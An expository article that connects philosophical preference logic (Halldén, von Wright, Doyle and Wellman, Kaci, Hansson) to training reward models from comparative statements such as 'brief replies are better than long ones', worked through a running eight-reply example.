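# Preference logic and learning reward models from comparative feedback in natural language

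## What is the gap between "A is better than B" and a reward model?

Preference logic is the part of philosophical logic that studies sentences of the form "A is better than B" and what follows from them. A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns one number, higher for a better answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other AI systems on human judgement. Preference logic is relevant to reward models because people often give feedback in sentences such as "short answers are better than long ones". That sentence is about answers in general, but a reward model has to score one particular answer, with its own length, tone and mistakes.

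### How a reward model learns

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does well, so someone has to define the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but it is unclear what formula would work for scrambling an egg or explaining a tax form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons instead of a formula. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred. The researchers fitted a reward function to those choices while training the system to score highly on it. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

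*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the same idea for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. For each prompt, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair gives a pairwise label, which is a record that the labeler chose one complete response over another. The team took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the network to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. They trained on all the pairs from one prompt together, because when they shuffled the pairs and treated each as a separate example, the network overfitted, meaning it learned the training data too closely and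 did worse on new comparisons. The trained network was the reward model, and the team used its output as the reward when training InstructGPT.

To get from labels to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator chooses response x over response y depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x) and r(y):

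P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Suppose x has a score of 6 and y a score of 5. Then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the annotator should pick x about 73% of the time. With equal scores the chance is one half. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.88 and a gap of 4 to 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player will beat the other. They also adjusted the formula by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better, and the original formula gives such mistakes almost no probability once the gap is large.

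The developer has the choices and needs the scores, so the training procedure adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If x scores 6 and y scores 5, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose x and 1.31 when the annotator chose y. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no result, applied to differences in reward. The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 6 has no meaning by itself.

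Developers still work this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same method for a chat system in production. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a carefully prompted language model often produces the labels, either in place of human annotators or alongside them. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons. He lists written critiques as one alternative, which provide a richer signal but are harder to collect, and which few developers use extensively.

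### What a sentence leaves open

An outcome is a complete alternative, with every relevant feature settled. For a chatbot, an outcome is one full response; philosophers more often mean a whole possible world. "A brief reply" is a partial description. It fixes one feature and leaves the others open, so it picks out a set of outcomes rather than a single one. A comparative statement, such as "Brief replies are better than long ones", compares two partial descriptions.

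Unlike outcomes, partial descriptions can overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who would rather have a dog than a cat. Their statement could express any of three comparisons of outcomes. They may mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. If they already own a cat, they may mean that having both would be better than having only the cat. If they already own a dog, they may mean that having only the dog is better than having both.

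A pairwise label identifies the two texts being compared, but not the reason for the choice. If an annotator picks a short, correct, friendly reply over a long, mistaken, curt one, the label doesn't show which of the three differences mattered. In a comparative statement, the speaker names the feature that matters but doesn't point to any two responses.

Comparative statements already influence reward models indirectly, through the instructions given to human labelers. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation of InstructGPT told labelers that "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." However, labelers should rate the more helpful response higher if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medical or legal advice. The guidelines also list avoiding overly long or rambling answers as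 an example of helpfulness. When the same team collected its training data, it had asked labelers to put helpfulness first. Labelers interpreted these instructions and ranked responses, and the team fitted the reward model to the rankings alone, without the text of the instructions.

### From a ranking to numbers

A ranking of outcomes is the intermediate step between a person's judgements and numerical scores. Logicians usually require the ranking to be at least a preorder, which means it is reflexive (each outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). A preorder can leave some pairs unranked, for example if someone can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse. A preorder that ranks every pair is called total.

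A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For a finite total preorder, we can easily build one by starting with the worst outcomes and counting upwards. If the ranking has gaps, we can still find numbers that respect every comparison the person made, but they will also order many of the pairs the person declined to compare. The same happens in reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those answers out of the data, but the fitted function still gave both clips a number.

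Only the order of the scores matters for ranking, so 1, 2, 3 gives the same ranking as 1, 20, 300. In a reward model, the gaps between scores matter too. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored option more often when the gap is 2 than when it is 1.

### A running example

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Suppose that replies differ only in whether they are accurate or not, brief or long, and polite or not, which gives eight possible outcomes. One user's utility function gives 4 points for accuracy, 2 for brevity and 1 for politeness, and nothing for their opposites.

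| Accuracy | Length | Manner | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | brief | polite | 7 |
| accurate | brief | not polite | 6 |
| accurate | long | polite | 5 |
| accurate | long | not polite | 4 |
| inaccurate | brief | polite | 3 |
| inaccurate | brief | not polite | 2 |
| inaccurate | long | polite | 1 |
| inaccurate | long | not polite | 0 |

No two outcomes tie, so the ranking is total. If the user also chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they will pick an accurate, brief, rude reply over an accurate, long, polite one about 73% of the time, because the two replies have the scores from the earlier case, 6 and 5.

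Eight outcomes make 28 pairs. A developer who collects pairwise labels learns about these pairs one at a time and has to recover the last column of the table (up to a constant) from the choices. A developer who hears "brief replies are better than long ones" learns about as many as 16 pairs at once, since four of the outcomes are brief and four are long. The saving grows quickly with the number of features, because twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million outcomes and over 500 billion pairs, while the sentence about brevity stays the same length. But the developer still has to work out which of those pairs the speaker meant.

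### Where preference logic came from

Aristotle discussed the structure of preferences in Book III of the *Topics*, and by the 1930s economists had made preference, rather than quantities of pleasure, their basic notion. Modern preference logic begins with Sören Halldén's book *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), Halldén added two connectives, "better than" and "equally as good as", to ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Some of his postulates for them are unsurprising, such as that if p is better than q, then q is not better than p, and that "better than" is transitive. A more contentious postulate makes "p is better than q" equivalent to "p without q is better than q without p", which would settle the case of the dog and the cat in favour of the first interpretation.

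Georg Henrik von Wright followed with *The Logic of Preference* (1963). He kept these three principles and added two more. One covers comparisons that contain "or", and the other became the source of the "all else being equal" reading: if p is better than q, then it must be better both when some unrelated fact r holds and when r does not. To test a set of preference statements, one rewrites them step by step until every comparison mentions every feature under discussion, then checks the result for contradictions. Both men worked on the sentences themselves to find out which comparisons a person is committed to after accepting certain others, whatever the comparisons are about. Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007), in *Everything else being equal*, point out that von Wright's method consists almost purely of manipulating formulas, with little account of what would make a preference statement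 true. Later logicians supplied such accounts by starting from a ranking of possible worlds.

### Three problems

Anyone training a reward model on comparative statements has to decide what each statement means. In the running example, the user who says that brief replies are better would choose an accurate, polite, brief reply (7) over an accurate, polite, long one (5), but would choose that long reply over an inaccurate brief one (3). The user would probably see no contradiction in this. So the statement might compare every brief reply with every long one, only replies that match in all other respects, or the average brief reply with the average long one. Logicians call the step from ranking single outcomes to comparing sets of outcomes "lifting", and they have proposed many ways to do it. In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) admitted that logicians had reached little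 consensus on even the basic laws of preference, and he suspected that they had been mixing up several concepts of preference.

Several preferences together can also fail to determine a ranking. Hansson (2001), in *Constructing Combinative Preferences*, imagines a music lover who prefers orchestral music to chamber music, and Baroque music to Romantic. Neither preference determines how this person ranks Baroque chamber music against a Romantic symphony. Likewise, a user who says that brief is better than long and polite better than rude has not said how to rank a brief, rude reply against a long, polite one. In the table the brief reply wins by 6 to 5, but only because brevity is worth 2 points and politeness 1, and the user never mentioned points. A logician can leave the pair unranked, but a reward model gives each reply a number, so whoever builds it needs some rule for how the two compare.

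Finally, statements can conflict. If x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, no utility function fits, because r(x) would have to be greater than itself. Conflicts also arise between people, and between a rule and its exceptions, as in OpenAI's guidelines. Training with the Bradley–Terry formula can still proceed in these cases because the formula treats contrary choices as chance. A logician has to reject one of the three statements about x, y and z, or find a reading on which they are consistent.

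## Why can "A is better than B" not mean that every A beats every B?

Suppose we know how a user ranks all eight replies in the running example, and we want to know whether "brief replies are better than long ones" is true of that user. The ranking determines the outcome of each of the 16 comparisons between a brief reply and a long one. The lifting problem is how to combine those outcomes into a verdict on brief replies as a group, which the ranking alone doesn't determine.

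*Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) lists 18 ways to lift a ranking from outcomes to sets of outcomes. Chang considers it natural to require of any such method that, when A and B each contain only one outcome, A and B are ranked the same way as those outcomes. This requirement places almost no restriction on how larger sets are compared. When A and B overlap, some logicians follow Halldén and exclude the outcomes they share. The running example avoids this complication because no reply is both brief and long.

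### Every A against every B

The simplest proposal is the strong reading. A is at least as good as B if

∀x ∈ A, ∀y ∈ B: x ≽ y

where ∀ means "for every" and x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, begin with this definition and then argue against it. Many useful generalisations fail the test. A knitwear manufacturer who knows that Danes are taller than Sicilians will send more large sizes to Denmark, and will be right to, although some Sicilians are taller than some Danes.

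"Brief is better than long" is also false if it means that every brief reply beats every long one. The brief replies in the running example score 7, 6, 3 and 2, and the long ones score 5, 4, 1 and 0. Brief replies win 12 of the 16 comparisons and lose the four in which an inaccurate brief reply, with 3 or 2 points, is compared with an accurate long one, with 5 or 4.

On the strong reading, the worst brief reply must be at least as good as the best long one, so brevity must be worth at least 5 points, as much as accuracy and politeness together. Someone could value one feature that much, but not several at once. If "accurate is better than inaccurate" also holds on the strong reading, accuracy must be worth at least as much as brevity and politeness together. Both conditions can hold only if politeness is worth nothing. If the user adds "polite is better than rude" on the same reading, all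 three features must be worth nothing.

### Only three grades are left

That calculation assumes that points add up. Doyle and Wellman have a more general theorem, which needs only a total preorder. Take several statements of the form "p is better than not-p" and interpret each by the strong reading. Suppose that any two of the descriptions are semi-independent, meaning that some outcome fits the first but not the second, and some outcome fits the second but not the first. Then:

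1. An outcome that fits every description is at least as good as any outcome that does not.
2. An outcome that fits at least one description is at least as good as any outcome that fits none.
3. All the outcomes that fit some descriptions but not others are equally good.

So the statements distinguish only a top grade, a bottom grade and one large tie in between.

Doyle and Wellman illustrate the problem with jobs. Suppose someone says that well-paid jobs are better than badly paid ones, and that jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. If each statement holds for every such pair of jobs, a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours because of the pay, and at most as good because of the hours, so the two tie. Every other well-paid job with long hours also ties with that badly paid job. All well-paid jobs with long hours therefore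 tie with each other, even if one is next door and another is across an ocean.

Doyle and Wellman's main objection is practical. People reveal their preferences a little at a time, and this person may want to add later that money matters more than free time. On the strong reading they can't, because their first two statements already imply that the two kinds of job are equally good.

In the running example, the three statements about accuracy, brevity and politeness put the 7-point reply at the top and the 0-point reply at the bottom. The six replies in between, with scores from 1 to 6, all tie. For example, an accurate, brief, rude reply (6) ties with an accurate, long, rude reply (4) because both tie with an inaccurate, long, polite reply (1). The inaccurate reply is polite and the other two are rude, so it is at least as good as either of them. They are accurate and it is not, so they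 are at least as good as it. All three are therefore equal, and a user who has said that brief replies are better than long ones is treated as indifferent between two replies that differ only in length.

Doyle and Wellman's definition allows ties, but *A Postulate-Based Analysis of Comparative Preference Statements* (Kaci, 2012) requires every A-outcome to be strictly better than every B-outcome. Two independent preferences are then enough for a contradiction. If a diner prefers fish to meat and white wine to red, the first preference puts fish with red wine above meat with white wine, and the second puts them in the opposite order, so no ranking satisfies both.

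Doyle and Wellman solved this by comparing outcomes only when they match in other respects, which is the ceteris paribus reading. Other logicians still compare whole sets, but they require less than every A beating every B.

### Best against best and worst against worst

One way to weaken the condition is to ask only that every B-outcome has some A-outcome at least as good:

∀y ∈ B, ∃x ∈ A: x ≽ y

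where ∃ means "for some". *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) uses this as the definition of an optimistic assessment. If the set of outcomes is finite and the ranking is total, the condition amounts to comparing the best A with the best B. When every B has some A at least as good, the best B does too, so the best A is at least as good as the best B. Conversely, if the best A matches the best B, it matches all the others.

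The pessimistic reading is the mirror image. Every A-outcome must have some B-outcome that is no better than it:

∀x ∈ A, ∃y ∈ B: x ≽ y

Under the same assumptions, this amounts to comparing the worst A with the worst B.

"Brief is better than long" passes both tests because the best brief reply scores 7 against 5 for the best long one, and the worst brief reply scores 2 against 0 for the worst long one. The user's preferences for accuracy and politeness also pass both tests, so one person can consistently make all three statements on either reading.

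The drawback of the weaker readings is that each statement rules out far fewer rankings. There are 40,320 ways to rank the eight replies without ties. On the strong reading, "brief is better than long" is true in 576 of them, because all four brief replies must come before all four long ones. On the optimistic reading, it is true in half of them, 20,160, because only the top reply must be brief. It would still be true if one brief reply came first, followed by every long reply and then the other three brief ones. The pessimistic reading also leaves half, those in which a long reply comes last. Requiring both conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Egli–Milner order, leaves 11,520 rankings. The weakest condition that Kaci considers, under which some A need only beat some B, leaves 39,744, nearly all of them.

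The strength of a reading also affects whether comparisons of sets are reflexive (every set is at least as good as itself) and transitive. A relation with both properties is a preorder, and Chang checks which ways of lifting preserve one. The strong reading isn't reflexive. It makes "brief replies are at least as good as brief replies" false, since the brief reply with 2 points is not at least as good as the one with 7. The "some against some" reading isn't transitive. An inaccurate brief reply (3) beats a polite long reply (1), and another polite long reply (5) beats the accurate, long, rude reply (4), but neither inaccurate brief reply (3 or 2) beats that last one. The optimistic and pessimistic readings preserve both properties. Chang explains this by restating each comparison as a series of tests. For the optimistic reading, the test for each outcome z is whether a set contains something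 at least as good as z, and A is at least as good as B if A passes every test that B passes. This relation is reflexive because every set passes the tests that it passes, and transitive because if A passes all of B's tests and B passes all of C's, then A passes all of C's.

If some outcomes are unranked, "best against best" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a user can't rank poems against proofs, but prefers a revised poem to a draft poem and a revised proof to a draft proof. For every draft there is a better revised text, so "revised is better than draft" holds in the form given above. But Kaci's definition of the optimistic reading requires a single A-outcome that beats every B-outcome, and neither revised text beats both drafts. *Reasoning about general preference relations* (Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer, 2022) distinguishes four meanings of "best", two of which differ here. Both revised texts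 are maximal, because nothing is strictly better than either, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as everything else.

The optimistic and pessimistic readings are weaker than the strong reading, but they tolerate exceptions. Kaci's example is a diner who prefers fish to meat, but prefers meat to fish when the wine is red. On the strong reading, these two preferences contradict each other, because fish with red wine would have to be both better and worse than meat with red wine. On the optimistic reading, both are true if fish with white wine comes first, the two meat menus tie for second, and fish with red wine comes last. Researchers originally proposed the two readings for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly".

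### Average against average

People may also switch between readings. Chang discusses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme if the description mentions survivors, and the gamble if it mentions deaths. In Chang's interpretation, they rank the possible outcomes the same way under both descriptions, but compare the worst outcomes when they read about survivors and the best outcomes when they read about deaths. The experiment can't confirm this, since a change in people's attitude to risk would produce the same choices.

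Chang also proves that changing the ranking of outcomes can't reproduce the effect of changing the lifting method. The proof uses descriptions that each fit only one outcome. Comparing two such descriptions is the same as comparing their outcomes, so any change to the ranking would change at least one of these comparisons. A developer who has chosen the wrong reading therefore can't compensate by adjusting the scores, because the adjusted scores would put some single responses in the wrong order.

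The two programmes are equal on one measure, since each saves 200 people on average. The expected-value reading compares averages of this kind. It comes from the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people assign desirability to descriptions as well as to complete outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, one divides A into mutually exclusive cases A₁, A₂ and so on, which together cover every way in which A could be true. The desirability of A is then

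Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A)

Here P(Aᵢ | A) is the probability of case Aᵢ given that A is true, and Σ means we add up the results for all the cases. A is better than B if Des(A) is greater than Des(B).

Suppose a user gives a reply 4 points for accuracy, 2 for brevity, 1 for politeness and none for length. Suppose also that 20% of a chatbot's brief replies and 90% of its long ones are accurate, and that half of each are polite. The desirability of a brief reply is then 0.2 × 4 + 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.3, and that of a long reply is 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.1. On the expected-value reading, "brief is better than long" is therefore false for this user. It would be true only if brevity were worth more than 2.8 points.

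The result depends on the chatbot as well as the user. If an improved version is accurate 90% of the time at either length, the averages become 6.1 for brief replies and 4.1 for long ones, so the same user with the same utility function will now say that brief replies are better. Jeffrey's formula captures this because it uses the probability of accuracy given length. A developer who heard the user of the older chatbot say "long replies are better" could easily make the mistake of training a reward model to favour length for its own sake.

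The expected-value reading also requires more information than a ranking. If the user's best reply were worth 20 points instead of 7, the ranking would stay the same, but the older chatbot's brief replies would average 4.6 instead of 3.3 and overtake the long ones. Doyle and Wellman avoid relying on utilities or probabilities this way. They accept that statistical interpretations of generic comparisons have merits, but doubt that such interpretations fit every common use.

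### What follows from a statement

The choice of reading also determines which further comparisons we can infer from the ones a person has stated. Kaci mentions recommender systems as an application, since they try to infer new preferences from a user's earlier ones. Kaci checked nine patterns of inference, using strict comparisons and removing the overlap between A and B in Halldén's way. One of these patterns, replacing a description with a logically equivalent one, is valid under the strong, optimistic and pessimistic readings. The other eight are in the table.

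| Pattern | Strong | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A is better than B, then B is not better than A | yes | yes | yes |
| If A and B are each better than C, then "A or B" is better than C | yes | yes | no |
| If "A or B" is better than C, then A and B are each better than C | no | no | yes |
| If A is better than B and better than C, then A is better than "B or C" | yes | no | yes |
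| If A is better than "B or C", then A is better than B and better than C | no | yes | no |
| If A is better than B, then "A or C" is better than "B or C" | yes | no | no |
| If A is better than B, then every special case of A is better than B | no | no | yes |
| If A is better than B, then A is better than every special case of B | no | yes | no |

The running example shows why the optimistic and pessimistic readings differ on special cases. On the optimistic reading, "brief is better than long" does not imply that inaccurate brief replies are better than long ones, because the best inaccurate brief reply scores 3 and the best long reply scores 5. On the pessimistic reading, it does imply this, because the worst inaccurate brief reply scores 2 and the worst long reply scores 0. But it doesn't follow on the pessimistic reading that brief replies are better than accurate long ones, because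 a brief reply can score as low as 2 and the worst accurate long reply scores 4. This does follow on the optimistic reading, because the best brief reply scores 7 and the best accurate long reply scores 5.

More surprisingly, the strong reading fails both patterns about special cases. If every A beats every B and the descriptions can't overlap, every special case of A beats every B too. When they can overlap, the strong reading leaves out the replies that fit both, and narrowing one description can bring some of those replies back into the comparison. For our user, "accurate is better than rude" is true on the strong reading, because the accurate polite replies (7 and 5) beat the inaccurate rude ones (2 and 0). But "accurate and long is better than rude" is false, because the accurate, brief, rude reply (6) now counts only as rude and beats the accurate, long, polite reply (5).

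Halpern, in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, gives a complete set of axioms for a strict version of the "every B has some better A" condition, without removing any overlap. Halpern reads the ordering as "more likely" rather than "better", but remarks that the two interpretations lead to much the same formal properties. Besides the ordinary rules of propositional logic, the main axioms are:

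- Nothing is better than itself.
- If A is better than B, then any wider description than A is better than any narrower description than B.
- If "A or B" is better than C, and "A or C" is better than B, then A is better than "B or C".

The last of these is easiest to understand with a total ranking. The best outcome can't be in C, because "A or B" contains something better than anything in C. It can't be in B either, for the same reason, so it must be in A. For total rankings, Halpern adds the axiom that if A is better than B, then for any C, either A is better than C or C is better than B.

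These axioms imply that if A is better than B and better than C, then A is better than "B or C". The optimistic reading fails this pattern in Kaci's table. Both results are correct, because Kaci removes the overlap and Halpern does not. With the overlap removed, our user ranks "brief" above "accurate and polite" (6 against 5) and above "accurate and rude" (7 against 4), but below "accurate" (3 against 5), because the two best brief replies are accurate and so drop out of the comparison. If the overlap is kept, "brief" is not strictly better than "accurate and polite", because the 7-point reply belongs to both, so the pattern does not apply.

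Halpern's axiom about wider descriptions suits likelihood better than value. If rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or hail" is more likely than snow. But if brief replies are better than long ones, the axiom also implies that "replies that are brief or inaccurate" are better than long ones. Adding bad outcomes to A never changes the preference for A over B, as long as A keeps its best outcome.

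On the expected-value reading, adding bad outcomes does lower the value of a description. Its characteristic principle is Averaging, which says that if A and B can't both be true, then B is at least as good as A exactly when "A or B" is at least as good as A and no better than B. If half of the older chatbot's replies are brief, "brief or long" has a desirability of 3.7, midway between 3.3 for "brief" and 4.1 for "long". "Brief or long" is as good as "brief" on the optimistic reading and as bad as "long" on the pessimistic one. A general preference can also reverse in special cases. The older chatbot's long replies are better on average than its brief ones, but its accurate brief replies average 6.5, above the 4.1 average for long replies.

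Halldén's system also contains contraposition, the principle that if A is better than B, then not-B is better than not-A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it, together with its "at least as good as" version, in a group of principles, some of which are controversial. Our user considers an accurate, brief, polite reply at least as good as an accurate one. By contraposition, an inaccurate reply should be at least as good as a reply that lacks at least one of the three virtues. The premise is true on the strong, optimistic and expected-value readings, but the conclusion is false on all three. It is false on the strong and optimistic readings because the best inaccurate reply scores 3, while a reply that lacks only politeness scores 6. It is false on the expected-value reading if all eight replies are equally likely, because inaccurate replies then average 1.5 and replies that lack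 at least one virtue average 3.

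## What does "all else being equal" hold fixed?

In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2001) recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant this ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things being equal", so he was comparing tables of much the same height, wood, finish and price. He did not mean that every round table is better than every square one.

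On this reading, "brief replies are better than long ones" applies to only four of the 16 pairs in the running example, those in which the replies match in accuracy and manner. The brief reply wins all four, by 7 to 5, 6 to 4, 3 to 1 and 2 to 0, so the statement is true of our user. It is true in 2,520 of the 40,320 ways to rank the eight replies without ties, compared with 576 on the strong reading and 20,160 on the optimistic one. The user can also say that accurate is better than inaccurate and polite better than rude. Together, the three statements leave 48 possible rankings. On the strong reading, the same statements left just three grades of reply.

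Finding the four pairs was easy because the example has only three features, and every combination of them exists. Real replies differ in more ways than anyone could list, so we need a rule for when two replies count as equal in other respects.

### Von Wright's rule: add the missing features

Von Wright's rule applies to sentences rather than outcomes. It is the last of his five principles. The first three, which he took over from Halldén, are asymmetry (two things can't each be better than the other), transitivity, and conjunctive expansion, which turns "A is better than B" into "A without B is better than B without A". The other two, which van Benthem and colleagues restate in modern notation, are:

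- Distribution: "A is better than B or C" is equivalent to "A is better than B, and A is better than C". The same goes for "or" on the better side. Someone who would rather fly than take a bus or a train would rather fly than take a bus, and would rather fly than take a train.
- Amplification: if neither A nor B mentions R, then "A is better than B" is equivalent to "A with R is better than B with R, and A without R is better than B without R".

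The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that von Wright justified conjunctive expansion by considering changes in what a person has. Suppose someone would rather have a dog than a cat. If they have both, they would rather lose the cat than the dog. If they have only a dog, they would rather keep it than swap it for a cat, and if they have only a cat, they would rather swap. If they have neither, they would rather get a dog than a cat. In all four situations, the choice is between having a dog without a cat and having a cat without a dog.

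To apply amplification to "brief is better than long", we first add accuracy. This gives two comparisons, accurate brief replies against accurate long ones and inaccurate brief replies against inaccurate long ones. Adding politeness splits each comparison in two. The four resulting comparisons mention every feature, so each compares a single pair of replies. These are the four pairs in which the brief reply won.

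We can test inferences in the same way. Suppose a user says that accurate is better than inaccurate and that brief is better than long, and we want to know whether accurate replies are therefore better than long ones. By conjunctive expansion, this conclusion means that accurate brief replies are better than inaccurate long ones. If we amplify the first statement, we get that accurate brief replies are better than inaccurate brief ones. If we amplify the second, we get that inaccurate brief replies are better than inaccurate long ones. The conclusion follows by transitivity.

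Amplification holds only when neither description mentions the added feature, so we can't replace R with any sentence we like, as we could replace a letter in a valid principle of ordinary logic. Suppose we replace R with something true of every reply, such as "the reply is brief or long". A reply "without R" is then impossible, so "brief is better than long" would imply that an impossible reply is better than an impossible reply. Asymmetry rules that out, because nothing can be better than itself. If we allowed free substitution, no statement of the form "A is better than B" could be true.

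The proviso prevents this, but it makes the result depend on wording. Suppose a developer starts to call replies "crisp" if they are both brief and polite. The sentence "crisp replies are better than long ones" doesn't contain the word "polite", so someone who applied amplification mechanically would add either "polite" or "rude" to both sides. They would then have to compare rude crisp replies, which can't exist, with rude long ones. Doyle and Wellman criticise von Wright for overlooking such difficulties. In their view, his logic supports only the simplest inferences because it lacks a proper account of when two outcomes are equivalent.

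### Contextual equivalence

Doyle and Wellman therefore define "other things being equal" as a relation between outcomes. For each set of descriptions under comparison, a contextual equivalence sorts the outcomes into groups, and outcomes in the same group count as equal in other respects. A is then at least as good as B if x ≽ y whenever

- x fits A but not B,
- y fits B but not A, and
- x and y are in the same group.

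A is strictly better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A.

For brevity, the obvious choice is to put two replies in the same group if they have the same accuracy and the same manner. Changing one feature while keeping all the others constant is also the idea behind CP-nets, which are graphs of conditional preferences. But the definition allows any other grouping, and the grouping can change the verdict:

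| Features that must match | Number of groups | Pairs to compare | Brief reply's worst result | Is brief at least as good as long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy and politeness | 4 | 4 | wins by 2 points | yes |
| accuracy | 2 | 8 | wins by 1 point | yes |
| politeness | 2 | 8 | loses by 2 points | no |
| none | 1 | 16 | loses by 3 points | no |
| accuracy, politeness and length | 8 | 0 | none | yes, by default |

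The responses we compare can differ in politeness, because this user values it less than brevity, but they must match in accuracy. If nothing has to match, we get the strong reading again. If length itself has to match, we can never compare a brief response with a long one, so "brief is at least as good as long" and "long is at least as good as brief" are both true by default.

The conditions "A but not B" and "B but not A" matter when descriptions overlap. If two replies are both accurate and only one is brief, comparing them shows whether brevity is good, but not whether accuracy is better than brevity. So "accurate is better than brief" compares accurate long replies with inaccurate brief ones. With manner held equal, the accurate replies win by 5 to 3 and by 4 to 2.

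The user can therefore add this statement to the earlier three, which was impossible on the strong reading. If the user also says that brief is better than polite, only two of the 40,320 rankings remain. They differ only in the order of the accurate, long, rude reply (4 points in the table of utilities) and the inaccurate, brief, polite one (3 points).

The same conditions make contraposition valid. "Not-B but not not-A" describes the same outcomes as "A but not B", so the contraposed statement compares the same pairs as the original.

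Under Doyle and Wellman's definition, A and B are also equally good whenever every A-outcome fits B, because there is then no outcome that fits A but not B to compare. "Accurate, brief, polite replies" therefore tie with "accurate replies", even though the accurate, brief, polite reply is better than every other accurate one.

### Hansson's selected pairs

Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, derives preferences between descriptions from a ranking of what he calls contextually complete alternatives. There must be at least two alternatives, each must be consistent, and all must settle the same questions. The eight replies qualify because each settles accuracy, length and manner. A possible world would also settle every other question, such as the weather in Lisbon. Hansson thinks smaller alternatives make the theory more plausible, since a speaker comparing two replies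 considers only a few aspects of them.

Hansson replaces "A but not B" with "A and, if possible, not B". *What is ceteris paribus preference?* defines this as adding "not B" only if B doesn't follow from A in the given set of alternatives. This removes the odd tie between "accurate, brief, polite replies" and "accurate replies". Every accurate, brief, polite reply is accurate, so we leave that description as it is. We remove the one reply that is also brief and polite from the accurate replies. The comparison is now between the reply with 7 points and those with 6, 5 and 4, so "accurate, brief, polite replies" comes out better.

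The next step is to decide which pairs matter. Any pair consisting of an alternative that fits the adjusted A and one that fits the adjusted B is a representation of the comparison. A representation function, f, selects the relevant pairs, and A is at least as good as B if

x ≽ y for every pair (x, y) that f selects.

"Brief is better than long" has 16 representations, each pairing a brief reply with a long one. For the ceteris paribus reading, the function f selects the four pairs whose replies match in accuracy and manner. Selecting all 16 pairs would give the strong reading, and selecting only the pair with the best brief reply and the best long reply would give the optimistic reading.

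This generality is useful, but the main question, what to hold equal, now becomes how to choose f. Hansson suggests basing f on similarity, so that we compare each A-alternative with the B-alternatives most like it in other respects. In the running example, the most similar long reply always has the same accuracy and manner, so we get the same four pairs. Similarity is more useful when no exact match exists.

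### A logic that names what stays equal

Van Benthem, Girard and Roy write the features to be held equal into the formula. They start from modal logic, the logic of what is true in some or all alternatives to a given situation, and attach a list of sentences, Γ, to its operators. Two outcomes agree on Γ if each sentence in the list is true of both or false of both. The operator [Γ]≤ means "in every outcome that agrees with this one on Γ and is at least as good". The operator [∅], which has an empty list and no ≤ sign, means "in every outcome".

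On the definition that van Benthem and colleagues give, "brief is better than long" becomes

[∅](brief → [accurate, polite]≤ brief)

The formula means that no long reply is at least as good as a brief reply with the same accuracy and manner. This is true in the running example. The 7-point brief reply has only one match, the long reply with 5 points, and the other three brief replies also beat their matches by 2 points. The definition works as intended only if the ranking is total. If the user couldn't rank a brief reply against its long match, the formula would still be true, even though the brief reply isn't better.

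If the list of features is finite, we could write out every case instead of using the new notation. Two yes-or-no features give four cases, from "accurate and polite" to "inaccurate and rude". With twenty features, a statement about one of them holds the other 19 equal, and those 19 can be combined in 524,288 ways.

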